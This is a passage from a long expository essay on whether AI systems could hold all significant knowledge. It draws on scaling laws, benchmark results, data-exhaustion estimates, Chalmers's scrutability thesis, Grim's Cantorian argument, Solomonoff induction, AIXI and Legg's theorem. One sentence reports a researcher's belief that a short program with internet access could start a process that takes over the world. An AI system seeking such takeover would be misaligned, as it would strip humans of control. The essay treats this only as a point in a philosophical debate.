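A simple model explains why gains slow down. Suppose people need the $k$-th most common fact with a frequency proportional to $1/k$, a pattern that linguists call Zipf's law. If there are $M$ facts and a system holds the $N$ most common, it has the fact it needs on a share of occasions equal to roughly

$$\frac{\ln N}{\ln M}$$

If there were a trillion facts in all, the most common million would cover about half of the occasions when a fact comes up, and the most common billion would cover three-quarters. Each tenfold increase in the number of facts held adds eight percentage points. A system could therefore seem to know half of everything while holding a millionth of the facts.

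Marcus Hutter studied a more general version in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021). His learner memorises each fact the first time it appears, and the frequency of the $k$-th fact falls as $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, with $\alpha > 0$. After $n$ examples, the learner has probably seen every fact with a frequency above $1/n$, which means roughly the first $n^{1/(1+\alpha)}$ facts. Its error rate on new examples shrinks as $n^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$. If $\alpha$ is 1, halving the error rate takes four times as many examples.

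In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that skills also come in separate pieces, which a network learns in order of usefulness. They trained small networks on hundreds of puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks mastered each puzzle abruptly, but their total error fell smoothly. Real language models show the same smooth curve. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a tenfold increase in parameters reduced the average prediction error by only about 16%. Other theories predict similar curves without assuming that knowledge comes in separate pieces, so the curves alone don't prove that it does.

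### Storing a fact and being able to use it

A model can store a fact and still fail to use it. In earlier work, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained on only one fixed biography of each invented person could recite it word for word but answered almost no questions about it. Varying the wording of the biographies solved the problem. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) similarly found that small models, when heavily compressed by rounding their parameters, still wrote rare words they could no longer define.

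A model can also recall a fact in one direction but not the other. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. Its training text had mostly stated these facts in one order. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues tested whether models could combine two facts, for example to name the winner of a tournament in the year a certain singer was born. The GPT-3 models failed about 40% of the time even when they could answer both halves separately, and larger versions did no better.

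Those models are now several generations old. Current ones usually write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps them combine facts but helps much less when a needed fact is missing. In Li's test, letting a model reason first raised scores by 2.3 points on average and made no difference on the most obscure questions.

### Test scores in 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A model gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer and gets nothing for declining to answer, and the totals are scaled to run from −100 to 100. In the first results, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

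Within a year the best score had risen to 54, even though the testers had removed questions that had become too easy. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has that score, and Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest share of right answers, 68%. The published figures imply that Gemini answers about 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly and mostly declines the rest, whereas Claude gets about 22% wrong. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro* reports that Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer in 88% of the cases where it didn't give the right one. For Gemini 4 Carbon the figure is 11%. Much of the improvement since 2025 therefore comes from models declining to answer instead of answering wrongly.

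Scores on harder academic questions have risen similarly. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to Humanity's Last Exam, whose 2,500 questions have definite answers that a quick web search won't find. Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that GPT-4o scored 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 scored 8%. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 55.5% in an earlier 2026 ranking. The exam tests reasoning as well as recall, so its scores are a weaker measure of how many facts a model holds.

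No human could come close to these scores across so many subjects. On GPQA Diamond, an older set of science questions, experts with doctorates in the relevant fields score 65%, while leading AI models had passed 90% by late 2025. So models already know more than any person, but the best one still misses almost a third of the Omniscience questions, all of which come from published sources.

A defender of the finite-knowledge claim can object that these tests measure only memory. A system with a search engine could look up the museum's founding date, just as a lawyer looks up a statute. Search makes storage much less important for simple questions. It helps less when the system has no sign that a relevant fact exists, or when the answer depends on a connection between thousands of documents that no single search would bring together.

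### Has AI already used up human knowledge?

In early 2025 Elon Musk said that AI companies had "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" in training in 2024 (TRT World, *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*). Lee Seongyeop of Korea University made the narrower claim that developers have already collected most of the text on the public web, and that adding more now brings in mainly repetitive or low-quality material (Asia Business Daily, *The Structural Limits of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

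Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the most detailed estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and later updated their figures to 2024. They estimated that Google indexes about 250 billion pages, each with about 7,000 bytes of text. At four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. Their full calculation gives 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is too low in quality to use, but developers can train on the higher-quality text several times. Allowing for both, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the update, puts the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens.

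The largest known training sets in 2024 had about 15 trillion tokens, and the typical size was growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. Villalobos and colleagues projected that developers would be using the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. Musk's claim was premature by their figures, though 2026 falls within their range. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) already describes developers as having plenty of computing power and too little good text.

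Developers are also still finding text they lack. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026) reports that AI companies have been buying old books in orders of up to a million, and that booksellers' sales rose fivefold within months. Google estimated in 2010 that the world had about 130 million different books. At 100,000 words each, they would come to roughly 16 trillion tokens, which is small compared with the web, but much of that text is carefully written. Social media and private messages hold far more, perhaps a quadrillion tokens each, though training on people's messages would seriously violate their privacy.

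Models also don't necessarily learn what a text contains when they train on it. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), earlier research found that models can train on the same text about four times with almost no loss of benefit, and that the gains end after about 40 passes. Yet Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed 100 to 1,000 encounters to store a fact well. Models may therefore never learn a fact that only one document mentions, however often developers reuse the document. Rewriting the document in different ways helps. When an AI model wrote 40 versions of each biography, models that trained on them stored almost as many facts per parameter as before.

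AI-generated text is a less promising source of new facts. A system can generate its own training data where it can check the results, as AlphaZero did by playing against itself. But it can't learn where an unmapped river runs by generating more text, and models that train repeatedly on one another's output tend to lose rare cases first.

### What people never wrote down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", and he called the unspoken part tacit knowledge. His best-known example was cycling. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers into a curve on that side. For a given angle of imbalance, the curvature must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright.

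Science depends on tacit knowledge too. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found no one who had succeeded from written sources alone. Every successful team had personal contact with people who already had a working laser, and some of them didn't know which details of their own design mattered.

Tacit knowledge can still leave traces in text. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that people cannot fully state the values they act on, yet language models pick up many of these values from the judgements in their training text. Models also pick up grammar, which native speakers use correctly without being able to explain it. Polanyi's point therefore does not rule out an AI system acquiring tacit knowledge. Manual skills leave fewer traces in writing, and a system would probably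 have to learn them from recordings or by practising with a body.

The written record also omits much of the knowledge that an economy runs on. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek described this as knowledge of particular places and moments, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. Only the people on the spot have it, and it soon goes out of date. Hayek argued that central planners could never collect it all in time, and that prices make this unnecessary. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why.

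Sensors and business software now record some of the knowledge Hayek had in mind. An AI agent with access to a shipping company's bookings could find the half-empty ship, but it would learn this from the company's data and have to check again the next day. A clerk's hunch that a customer is about to cancel may never appear in any database.

A model's training data also ends on a certain date. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but trained it on data that stopped in January of that year. A model with a search engine can look up later news once somebody has published it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text to the internet in 2024. Each day's text came to around a trillion tokens, more than 150 times the length of English Wikipedia.

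## Could every truth be derived from a small set of basic truths?

The written record could keep growing even if everything in it follows from a much smaller set of truths. Chalmers (2012) gives the most careful defence of this view in *Constructing the World*, where he argues that a perfect reasoner could work out every truth from a base that uses only a few kinds of concept. He builds on Laplace's imagined intellect but gives it more information to start from.

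### Scrutability

To know something a priori is to know it without relying on observation, as people know that 7 is prime. Chalmers's thesis, which he calls a priori scrutability, is that there is a compact class of basic truths such that, for any truth $M$, an ideal reasoner could know a priori that if the basic truths hold, then $M$ holds. The ideal reasoner makes no mistakes and has unlimited time and memory.

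A class of truths is compact if it uses only a few families of concepts, such as those of physics or mathematics. Chalmers would like ten families at most and would accept twenty, but he thinks a hundred would be too many. The basic truths should rarely use words like "London", "kangaroo" and "table", because truths about London are among those the reasoner has to work out. He also rules out trivial derivations, such as deriving all truths from a single number whose digits encode every true sentence.

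Rudolf Carnap had tried something more ambitious in 1928, when he set out to define every concept in terms of a single one, the similarity between experiences. Most philosophers think he failed, partly because ordinary words are hard to define. For example, many philosophers defined knowledge as justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In one of them, Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has just sold the Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet it isn't knowledge. Philosophers then tried longer definitions, some with fourteen clauses, and found counterexamples to those as well.

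Chalmers notes that readers can tell that Smith lacks knowledge from a description that never uses the word "know". He concludes that truths about knowledge can follow from other truths even if nobody can define knowledge.

### What the base contains

Chalmers starts with physics and adds something wherever physics seems to leave a gap. He calls the result PQTI.

| Part | Contents | Why Chalmers includes it |
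|---|---|---|
| P (physics) | the laws, and the physical properties of things throughout space and time | the laws and the present state may leave several futures open, as quantum mechanics suggests |
| Q (experience) | what it is like to be each conscious being | physics doesn't seem to tell someone who has never seen colours what red looks like |
| T ("that's all") | one statement that the rest of the base leaves nothing out | a list of what exists does not by itself imply that there are no ghosts |
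| I (indexical truths) | who and where the reasoner is, and what time it is | a full history of the universe doesn't tell a reader that today is Tuesday |

This base uses few concepts but contains an enormous number of truths, because P describes every particle at every moment. A single glass of water contains about $8 \times 10^{24}$ molecules. Recording where each one is at one instant, to within roughly the width of an atom, takes about 90 bits per molecule, or $9 \times 10^{25}$ bytes in all. That is around 50 billion times as much as all the text on the pages that Google indexes. If the laws are deterministic, a record of one instant could replace the whole history, but it would still have to cover the entire universe.

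Most of PQTI therefore consists of particular facts that someone would have to observe. Even if Chalmers is right, his thesis does not support the idea that the knowledge behind human expertise would fit in a small number of books.

### The Cosmoscope

To show that ordinary truths follow from this base, Chalmers imagines a device called a Cosmoscope, which Donaldson (2014) compares to a science-fiction version of Google Maps. The Cosmoscope stores all of PQTI and can display any part of the universe at any time. It also lets its user have the experiences of any conscious being, marks the user's own position, and simulates what would have happened in other circumstances.

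With a Cosmoscope, a reasonably intelligent person could identify Jack the Ripper by zooming in on the London murders of 1888 and following the killer home. They could also find out whether there is life on other planets or whether there will be a third world war. The question about war would not require forecasting, because the base already includes the future. Chalmers argues that the device would reveal any ordinary truth, leaving mathematics, morality and other hard cases for later. Since the device presents only the information in PQTI, he concludes that ordinary truths follow from PQTI.

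Garrett (2013), in another review called *Constructing the World*, complains that this is circular. Replacing the technical terms with their definitions makes the premise that a Cosmoscope user could know every ordinary truth look the same as the conclusion. This seems a fair criticism of the formal argument. But readers can still test the premise on examples, and it is hard to think of an everyday question that a Cosmoscope user could not answer.

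### Moving the evidence into the premises

A Cosmoscope user also uses knowledge from ordinary life, such as what water looks like and how people behave, so the thought experiment doesn't show that the base is enough on its own. Chalmers tries to solve this problem with a step he calls frontloading. If some evidence $E$ supports a conclusion, a person can suppose $E$ without believing it and reason to the same conclusion. The person then knows that if $E$ holds, so does the conclusion, and this knowledge doesn't depend on $E$.

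In Donaldson's example, Aurel has never been to Australia but knows from maps, pictures and other people that Sydney has an opera house. Even without trusting any of this evidence, Aurel could know that if it all exists, then so does the opera house. Applied to the base, the argument runs as follows:

1. With the help of evidence $E$, someone can know that if PQTI holds, then $M$ holds.
2. By frontloading, that person can know without relying on $E$ that if PQTI and $E$ both hold, then $M$ holds.
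3. $E$ itself follows a priori from PQTI.
4. So the person can know a priori that if PQTI holds, then $M$ holds.

Donaldson wonders whether anyone could suspend judgement about all their evidence at once. Heck (2018), in *The Frontloading Argument*, accepts the second step and attacks the third. The evidence might include knowledge about water, kangaroos, or right and wrong, and it is unclear whether such knowledge follows from PQTI. Chalmers answers that whatever people can know, they could in principle know from "core evidence", meaning what they notice about their own experience and the shapes, colours and similar qualities they perceive around them. Heck replies that this helps only if core evidence is enough without any other background knowledge. That assumption would already imply Chalmers's conclusion, so anyone who doubts the conclusion will also doubt the assumption.

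Heck does not try to show that the conclusion is false. A defender of the finite-knowledge claim may not need that conclusion, because an AI system can also use what it has learned from experience. It would be enough if every truth followed from the base together with this background knowledge. Chalmers also defends this weaker thesis, but Heck does not find his arguments for it convincing.

### Mathematics and morality

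Gödel's theorem is an obvious problem, since any usable list of axioms leaves some mathematical truths unproved. Chalmers replies that a truth may be knowable a priori even if it can't be proved from a particular set of axioms. His ideal reasoner can also survey infinitely long proofs, so it could establish that a machine never halts by going through each of the machine's infinitely many steps.

The continuum hypothesis is a harder case, because no amount of checking whole numbers would settle it. A defender could say that it is neither true nor false, since Chalmers applies his thesis only to statements that are determinately true, or could add more mathematical principles to the base, which Chalmers is willing to do. Garrett points out that some philosophers think people can derive moral truths only from other moral truths. Chalmers disagrees, but he is similarly willing to add moral concepts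 to the base if necessary.

These replies protect the thesis, but they take it further from anything a computer could do. No program can settle every question about which programs halt, so a reasoner that can is not a program. If the base instead contained enough extra mathematics for an ordinary program to derive the answers, no program could list the base. The base would still count as compact, because mathematics is a single family of concepts.

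### Truths that nobody can know

Frederick Fitch published a short argument in 1963 that some truths are unknowable unless people eventually know every truth. He credited it to an anonymous referee, whom historians have since identified as Alonzo Church. Suppose that Laplace had an even number of hairs on his head on his fortieth birthday and that nobody ever finds this out. Then it is true that "Laplace had an even number of hairs that day, and nobody ever knows it." But if anyone knew this whole statement, they would know its first half, which would make its second half false, so nobody can ever know it.

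Chalmers avoids the paradox because his thesis is conditional. A reasoner outside our world could know that if PQTI holds, then Laplace had an even number of hairs and nobody in that world ever knows it. The reasoner's knowledge doesn't make the statement false, because the reasoner isn't in that world. An AI system inside the world couldn't know that Laplace had an even number of hairs and that nobody ever knows it, because its own knowledge would make the second part false. It faces a related problem with predictions about itself, since it could predict what it will do and then do something else. Such truths show that literal omniscience is impossible for it, but few of them would matter to anyone.

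### Logical omniscience

The gap between real reasoners and Chalmers's ideal one matters much more in practice. Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the problem of logical omniscience. In 1962 Jaakko Hintikka proposed what became the standard formal model of knowledge. In this model, a person knows a statement if it is true in every possible world compatible with what the person knows. Suppose Ann knows $p$, and $q$ follows from $p$. Then $q$ is true in every world where $p$ is true, so by this definition Ann knows $q$ too. Anyone who knew the rules of arithmetic would therefore know the prime factors of RSA-2048.

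A more modest rule, that people know whatever follows from their knowledge by one easy step, doesn't solve the problem. Once they have taken that step, the rule applies again, and after enough repetitions it covers proofs of any length. Each step in the computer-checked proof of the four color theorem is simple enough for a program to verify, so the rule implies that everyone who understood the axioms knew the theorem was true long before anybody found the proof.

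Aaronson has suggested that people count as knowing the answers to a type of question only if they have an efficient way to compute them. By that standard, someone who can do long multiplication knows the product of any two whole numbers, but not the factors of every whole number. This standard is much closer to how people ordinarily use the word "know".

Chalmers's ideal reasoner needs no efficient methods. Suppose the only way to answer a question is to check every setting of 400 on-off switches. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{120}$ settings, more than the number of operations Lloyd estimated the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang. The ideal reasoner would check them all. Heck thinks such idealisations are so extreme that they cast doubt on how much Chalmers's theory can tell us about human thought. The same doubt applies to AI systems, which may reason far better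 than any human but are also finite.

### Grim's argument that there is no set of all truths

So far the discussion has assumed that it makes sense to speak of all truths together. The philosopher Patrick Grim argued in 1984 that they can't form a set. Plantinga and Grim (1993), in *Truth, Omniscience, and Cantorian Arguments*, restate and debate the argument:

1. Suppose there is a set $T$ of all truths.
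2. Consider every subset of $T$. A set with three members, for example, has eight subsets, counting the empty set and the whole set.
3. Pick some truth $t_1$. For each subset, there is a different truth about whether $t_1$ belongs to it.
4. So there are at least as many truths as there are subsets of $T$.
5. But every set has more subsets than members.
6. So there are more truths than $T$ contains, which contradicts the first step.

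Georg Cantor proved the fifth step, which holds even for infinite sets. Suppose someone pairs each truth with a subset of $T$ so that no subset is left over. The truths that don't belong to the subset they are paired with form a subset of $T$ themselves, so this subset must be paired with some truth $d$. If $d$ belongs to this subset, then by definition it doesn't, and if it doesn't, then it does. This is a contradiction, so the pairing must leave out at least one subset.

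One response is to change the set theory. Some versions allow "proper classes", which are collections too large to be sets and cannot be members of other collections. Grim (1986), in *On Sets and Worlds*, objects that we should at least be able to pair a class of all truths with the class of all falsehoods. Christopher Menzel had suggested dropping the axiom that every set has a set of all its subsets. Grim replies that there would still be more truths about sets of truths than members of $T$, even though $T$ is supposed to contain them all.

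Alvin Plantinga accepts that there is no set of all truths but denies that this matters. He argues that people can say every proposition is either true or not true without gathering all propositions into a set, and that an all-knowing being could likewise know every truth. Grim answers with a version of the argument that uses properties instead of sets. Plantinga rejects its premise that there is always a property corresponding to Cantor's troublesome collection. He is more confident that people can talk about all propositions than of this premise, which resembles assumptions already known to lead to contradictions.

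Lembke (2012) finds Plantinga's case decisive and considers Grim's argument self-defeating. Catterson (2023), in *Truth without truths*, argues that "truth" isn't the right sort of word to pick out a collection of objects. Beall, in *A neglected response to the Grim result*, considers a reply based on the theory that two statements express the same truth if they are true in exactly the same possible worlds. Facts about which members a set has could not have been different, so on this theory they are all one truth, and the third step of Grim's argument fails. But the theory also implies logical omniscience, meaning that people know every consequence of what they believe.

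Grim's argument matters less for AI than for theology. A question that a person can type is a finite string of characters, and so is its answer. There are only as many finite strings as there are whole numbers, so the true sentences of a precisely defined language do form a set. Most of the extra truths in Grim's argument are about sets that no sentence could single out. The argument also does not refute Chalmers, since a small set of basic truths can have any number of consequences.

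### Do answers always bring new questions?

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in *The Limits of Science* (1984) that enquiry has no natural end because answers raise new questions. He took the idea from Immanuel Kant. People can't ask a question until they have discovered what it presupposes. Isaac Newton could not have wondered whether plutonium is radioactive, because he had no concept of plutonium or radioactivity. Once physicists had both concepts, they could ask how quickly plutonium decays, what it decays into and how much will sustain a chain reaction.

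New answers can also get rid of old questions. Chemists stopped asking how much phlogiston weighs when they concluded that it didn't exist. Rescher's argument therefore requires only that new questions keep appearing, not that the number of open questions keeps rising.

This is a plausible reading of the history of science, but it isn't a proof. Some questions can be fully answered. Explorers have found all the continents, and the tables for Awari give the value of every position in the game. A player can still ask why a certain position is a win, or which winning positions are hardest for people to play, but those questions involve ideas that aren't in the rules. Even if questions never run out, most of them might be trivial.

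### Significant knowledge

That leaves the more modest claim that there are infinitely many truths but only finitely many important ones. Ian McEwan had something close to this in mind when he asked about "all significant knowledge".

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what people would live for if technology had solved their practical problems, Nick Bostrom suggests that a civilisation with very advanced AI might make the deepest discoveries fairly early. People could make discoveries such as evolution by natural selection and relativity only once, and later discoveries might concern smaller and smaller details. Something similar may already happen within a single life, since an adult rarely learns anything as profound as an infant's discovery that objects still exist when they are out of sight. Bostrom separates this worry from boredom, because people might alter their brains so that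 they never felt bored, but that wouldn't give them anything more important to discover.

Rescher expected important discoveries to become rarer but never stop. In earlier work on scientific progress, he proposed that if researchers have made $N$ findings, the number of important ones grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$, and the number of first-rate ones only as the logarithm of $N$. Going from a million findings to 100 million would raise the number of important ones from 1,000 to 10,000 but lower their share from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. These formulas are rough guesses, and nobody can test them without first deciding which findings are important.

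People often misjudge which knowledge will prove important. The mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had yet found a warlike use for number theory, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would for many years. Governments now protect military secrets with encryption based on it. A list of the important open questions in 1960 would probably not have included what lives in hot springs. Later that decade, biologists found a bacterium in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park. Two decades later, one of its enzymes made it practical to copy DNA automatically, a technique that laboratories now use to diagnose infections and identify criminals.

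How important a fact is also depends on who needs it. Bostrom's worry is most convincing for discoveries that would impress anyone, such as the basic laws of nature, and there may well be a limited number of those. But a shipping agent needs to know which vessel has room today, and a patient needs to know whether a lump is cancer. Neither fact is a great discovery, yet people will keep needing new facts of this kind.

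## Could one learning method take the place of a body of knowledge?

If people will always need new facts, no fixed body of knowledge can be enough, but a short method of learning might be. A system with such a method could start out knowing almost nothing and learn whatever a task required. The AI researcher François Chollet similarly distinguishes intelligence from skill. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) explains that he regards strength at chess or Go as a skill, which developers can inflate with training data, and intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills.

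### Endless subjects and a short algorithm

In March 2025 the AI safety researcher Kaarel posted a series of notes arguing that mathematics, technology and thinking itself are endless, meaning that the progress still to be made will always outweigh the progress made so far. An unlimited supply of discoveries isn't enough to make a subject endless in this sense. If the first discovery were worth 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on, the total would be 2, and researchers could get as close to finishing as they liked. If the values were instead 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total would have no limit. But the first million discoveries would be worth only about 14.4 together, and reaching twice that would take about 1.8 trillion discoveries in all. A subject can therefore be endless in Kaarel's sense while each new discovery adds almost nothing.

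Kaarel mostly assumes that mathematics is endless and admits that the assumption needs better support. The rest of the argument extends this to other subjects. *Infinitude spreads*, one of the notes, argues that if a subject is endless, so is the question of how to do it well. The tools mathematicians think with, such as vector spaces, are part of mathematics, so endless mathematics brings endless ways to think. Ways of thinking are also a kind of technology. Kaarel concludes that no finite insight could capture a decent part of how to think.

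Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, disagrees. He accepts that there may be infinitely many things to learn, infinitely many strategies for thinking about them, and further strategies for choosing among those. But he thinks a short, understandable learning algorithm can find all of them, and that human genes build such an algorithm into every brain.

Byrnes also thinks that the algorithm's exact settings matter little. These settings determine, for example, how many times a learner must see A, then B, then C before it expects C after A and B, and whether it still expects C if the pattern holds 72 times and then fails twice. The best settings depend on how regular the surroundings are and how bad a mistake would be, but many settings work. AlphaZero became superhuman even though nobody found the best settings for it. If perfect settings had halved the number of practice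 games, he says, they would have saved about 12 hours.

Kaarel answered that the useful question is how fast a method finds things. A program that checks every possible string of symbols will eventually find a proof of any provable statement, but nobody would call it intelligent. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a short program that is much cleverer but can also be extremely slow. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives each $\ell$-bit program a $2^{-\ell}$ share of the time, and checks every answer. On problems with checkable answers, such as factoring, it takes at most about $2^\ell$ times as long as the best program, if that program is $\ell$ bits long. It is therefore already within a fixed factor of every factoring method that anyone will ever invent, but if the best method takes 10,000 bits to write down, that factor is about $10^{3010}$.

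The brain's algorithm is not that slow, but Kaarel doubts that evolution gave newborns anything close to the best way of doing mathematics, since it has barely produced even the wheel. People also acquire new ways of learning as they grow up. For example, adults do much of their learning through language, which newborns don't have. Kaarel compares knowing a newborn's algorithm to knowing the laws of physics. Stars, cells and mathematicians all arise under those laws, but someone who knew only the laws would not understand how.

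The two agree that a small starting point could lead to enormous ability, and neither expects the resulting system to run out of things to learn. Kaarel thinks that building an artificial newborn that thinks 100 times faster than a person is a finite problem. Kaarel is even fairly sure that there is a 1,000-line program that, run on a laptop with internet access, would start a process that took over the world. The two disagree about how much of the resulting system a person would understand by understanding its starting point.

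Kaarel and Byrnes also measure progress differently. Kaarel concedes in a footnote to *infinitude spreads* that the claim depends on how one measures progress, and elsewhere in the notes that mathematics may look finite to someone who only wants a proof of one theorem. Byrnes asks whether a system would be superhumanly fast and competent at everything it tried. A system could pass that test after learning a vanishingly small share of what there is to know.

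### The human brain as evidence

People's versatility is the best evidence for Byrnes's view. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that people fly faster than falcons and dive deeper than whales in machines they designed, although their ancestors did neither. It adds that bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, whereas a person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure.

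*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts two explanations of how the brain learns. Either evolution built many specialised modules that learn only within narrow limits, or most of the brain runs the same general learning algorithm. An experiment from 2000 supports the second explanation. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets into the pathway for hearing. When the ferrets grew up and were shown lights that reached them only through this pathway, they responded to the lights as things they saw, not as sounds.

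Genes also have too little room to specify what an adult knows. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 775 megabytes, while an adult brain has around 100 trillion connections, so there is about one bit for every 16,000 connections. But 775 megabytes is long compared with a textbook, and nobody has shown how much of that is needed to specify the learning algorithm. As another reader of the exchange objected, nobody has written the algorithm down either, so calling it understandable is a prediction.

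The same reader argued that a learner may be unable to form the right hypothesis, in which case more evidence won't help. No amount of data would lead a chimpanzee to general relativity. People could have similar blind spots without knowing it, since noticing one would require the idea they cannot form.

Human versatility is hard to explain on Kaarel's view too. If good thinking relies on endlessly many separate tools, it is surprising that people who are good at one thing are so often good at others. Kaarel concedes this tension and leaves it unresolved. Perhaps some tools, such as language and arithmetic, help almost everywhere, but then a fairly small set of tools would matter more than Kaarel's view suggests.

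### Solomonoff induction

Mathematicians do have one general learning method that fits into a line or two. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964 as a way of predicting the next digit in any sequence of 0s and 1s. It considers every program that could be producing the sequence and gives shorter programs more weight. If the digits so far are $x$, the total weight of the programs that agree with them is

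$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the computer that runs the programs, $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and the sum leaves out programs that extend one already counted. The predicted probability that the next digit is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$. After 0101010101, a very short program that prints 01 forever has far more weight than any program that prints the same ten digits and then does something else, so the method predicts another 0.

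It is easy to prove that this works. Suppose the method always guesses the digit with more weight behind it. Whenever it is wrong, the programs that predicted that digit drop out, and they held at least half of the remaining weight. The total starts at 1 or less, so after $k$ mistakes at most $2^{-k}$ is left. But the program that produces the sequence never drops out, and if it has $\ell$ bits, its weight is $2^{-\ell}$. The method can therefore make at most $\ell$ mistakes. For a sequence from a 1,000-bit program, the method makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence runs. Solomonoff proved a similar limit for sequences that are partly random.

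This supports Byrnes's remark about settings. The main setting here is the programming language. If an interpreter of $c$ bits can translate from one language to another, switching languages adds at most $c$ to the limit on mistakes. That increase is negligible for a learner with billions of observations but could matter a great deal for one with only a few dozen.

However, no computer can carry out this method, because finding $M(x)$ requires determining which programs will eventually print $x$. A program that has printed nothing for a year may be about to print the next digit, or it may run forever without printing anything more. Because of the halting problem, no general procedure can determine which. A computer can only run more programs for longer, which raises its estimate of $M(x)$ towards the true value but doesn't show how close the estimate is.

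### AIXI

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from predicting to acting. His ideal agent, AIXI, takes an action $a$ at each step and receives a percept $e$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r$. At step $t$, with $m$ as the last step it plans for, it chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} \left(r_t + \cdots + r_m\right) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) = e_1 \ldots e_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

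The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum applies Solomonoff's weighting to every program $q$ that could be the environment and fits the agent's whole history. The bracket adds up the rewards in one possible future. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might do and pick the best action at each step. With only two actions and two percepts, looking ten steps ahead involves about a million futures, and each requires a sum over all programs.

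*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Hutter, 2026) explains that no agent can earn a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable environments with Solomonoff's weights. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. AIXI is uncomputable, like the predictor inside it. Programs can approximate it and improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts for steady gains.

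The choice of language matters much more for an agent than for a predictor. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a badly chosen language can make AIXI behave terribly forever. Suppose the language gives high weight to a world in which departing from a fixed routine leads to endless punishment. AIXI then sticks to the routine and never collects the evidence that would correct its assumptions. Byrnes's claim that starting assumptions stop mattering after enough observations therefore holds only if the learner makes the right observations.

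AIXI also cannot represent itself, because it considers only computable environments and any world that contained AIXI would be uncomputable. Genewein and colleagues report that researchers have recently extended the theory to agents that are part of their own world. They also suggest that training a large model to predict internet text resembles a limited version of Solomonoff's method, which would help explain why one training procedure has produced such varied abilities. They acknowledge that this argument is incomplete.

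### Legg's theorem

Solomonoff's method is very general, but it can't run on a real computer. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved in 2006 that there is a limit to how general a short program can be if it does run on one. He counted a predictor as learning a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it.

For any computable predictor of binary sequences, a second program can run the predictor on the digits so far and print the opposite of the digit it predicts next. The predictor is then wrong about every digit of the resulting sequence. The second program consists of the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so it is only slightly longer. A predictor that learns every sequence generated by a program of up to $n$ bits must therefore be almost $n$ bits long itself. For example, a one-megabyte predictor must fail on some sequence whose program is barely longer than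 a megabyte.

Legg also proved, by an argument much like Chaitin's, that any usable set of axioms that proves nothing false has a limit on how general it can prove any particular predictor to be.

The theorem weakens Byrnes's position less than it seems to. A sequence that contradicts one particular predictor at every step is unlikely to occur in nature. It is more likely to come from an opponent, such as the Go program that researchers trained purely to beat KataGo. The length limit also covers everything the learner starts with, so if a short program has read a trillion bits of text before the test, the limit applies to the program and the text together. A short algorithm could therefore become a very general predictor, but only by taking in a large amount of knowledge.

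### What "no free lunch" means

In 1996 David Wolpert proved the first of several results known as no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose a learner has seen the answers to some yes-or-no questions and must predict ten more. If all 1,024 possible combinations of those ten answers are equally likely, whatever the learner has already seen, every method gets five right on average, including one that always predicts the opposite of what the pattern suggests. Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar result for search methods in 1997.

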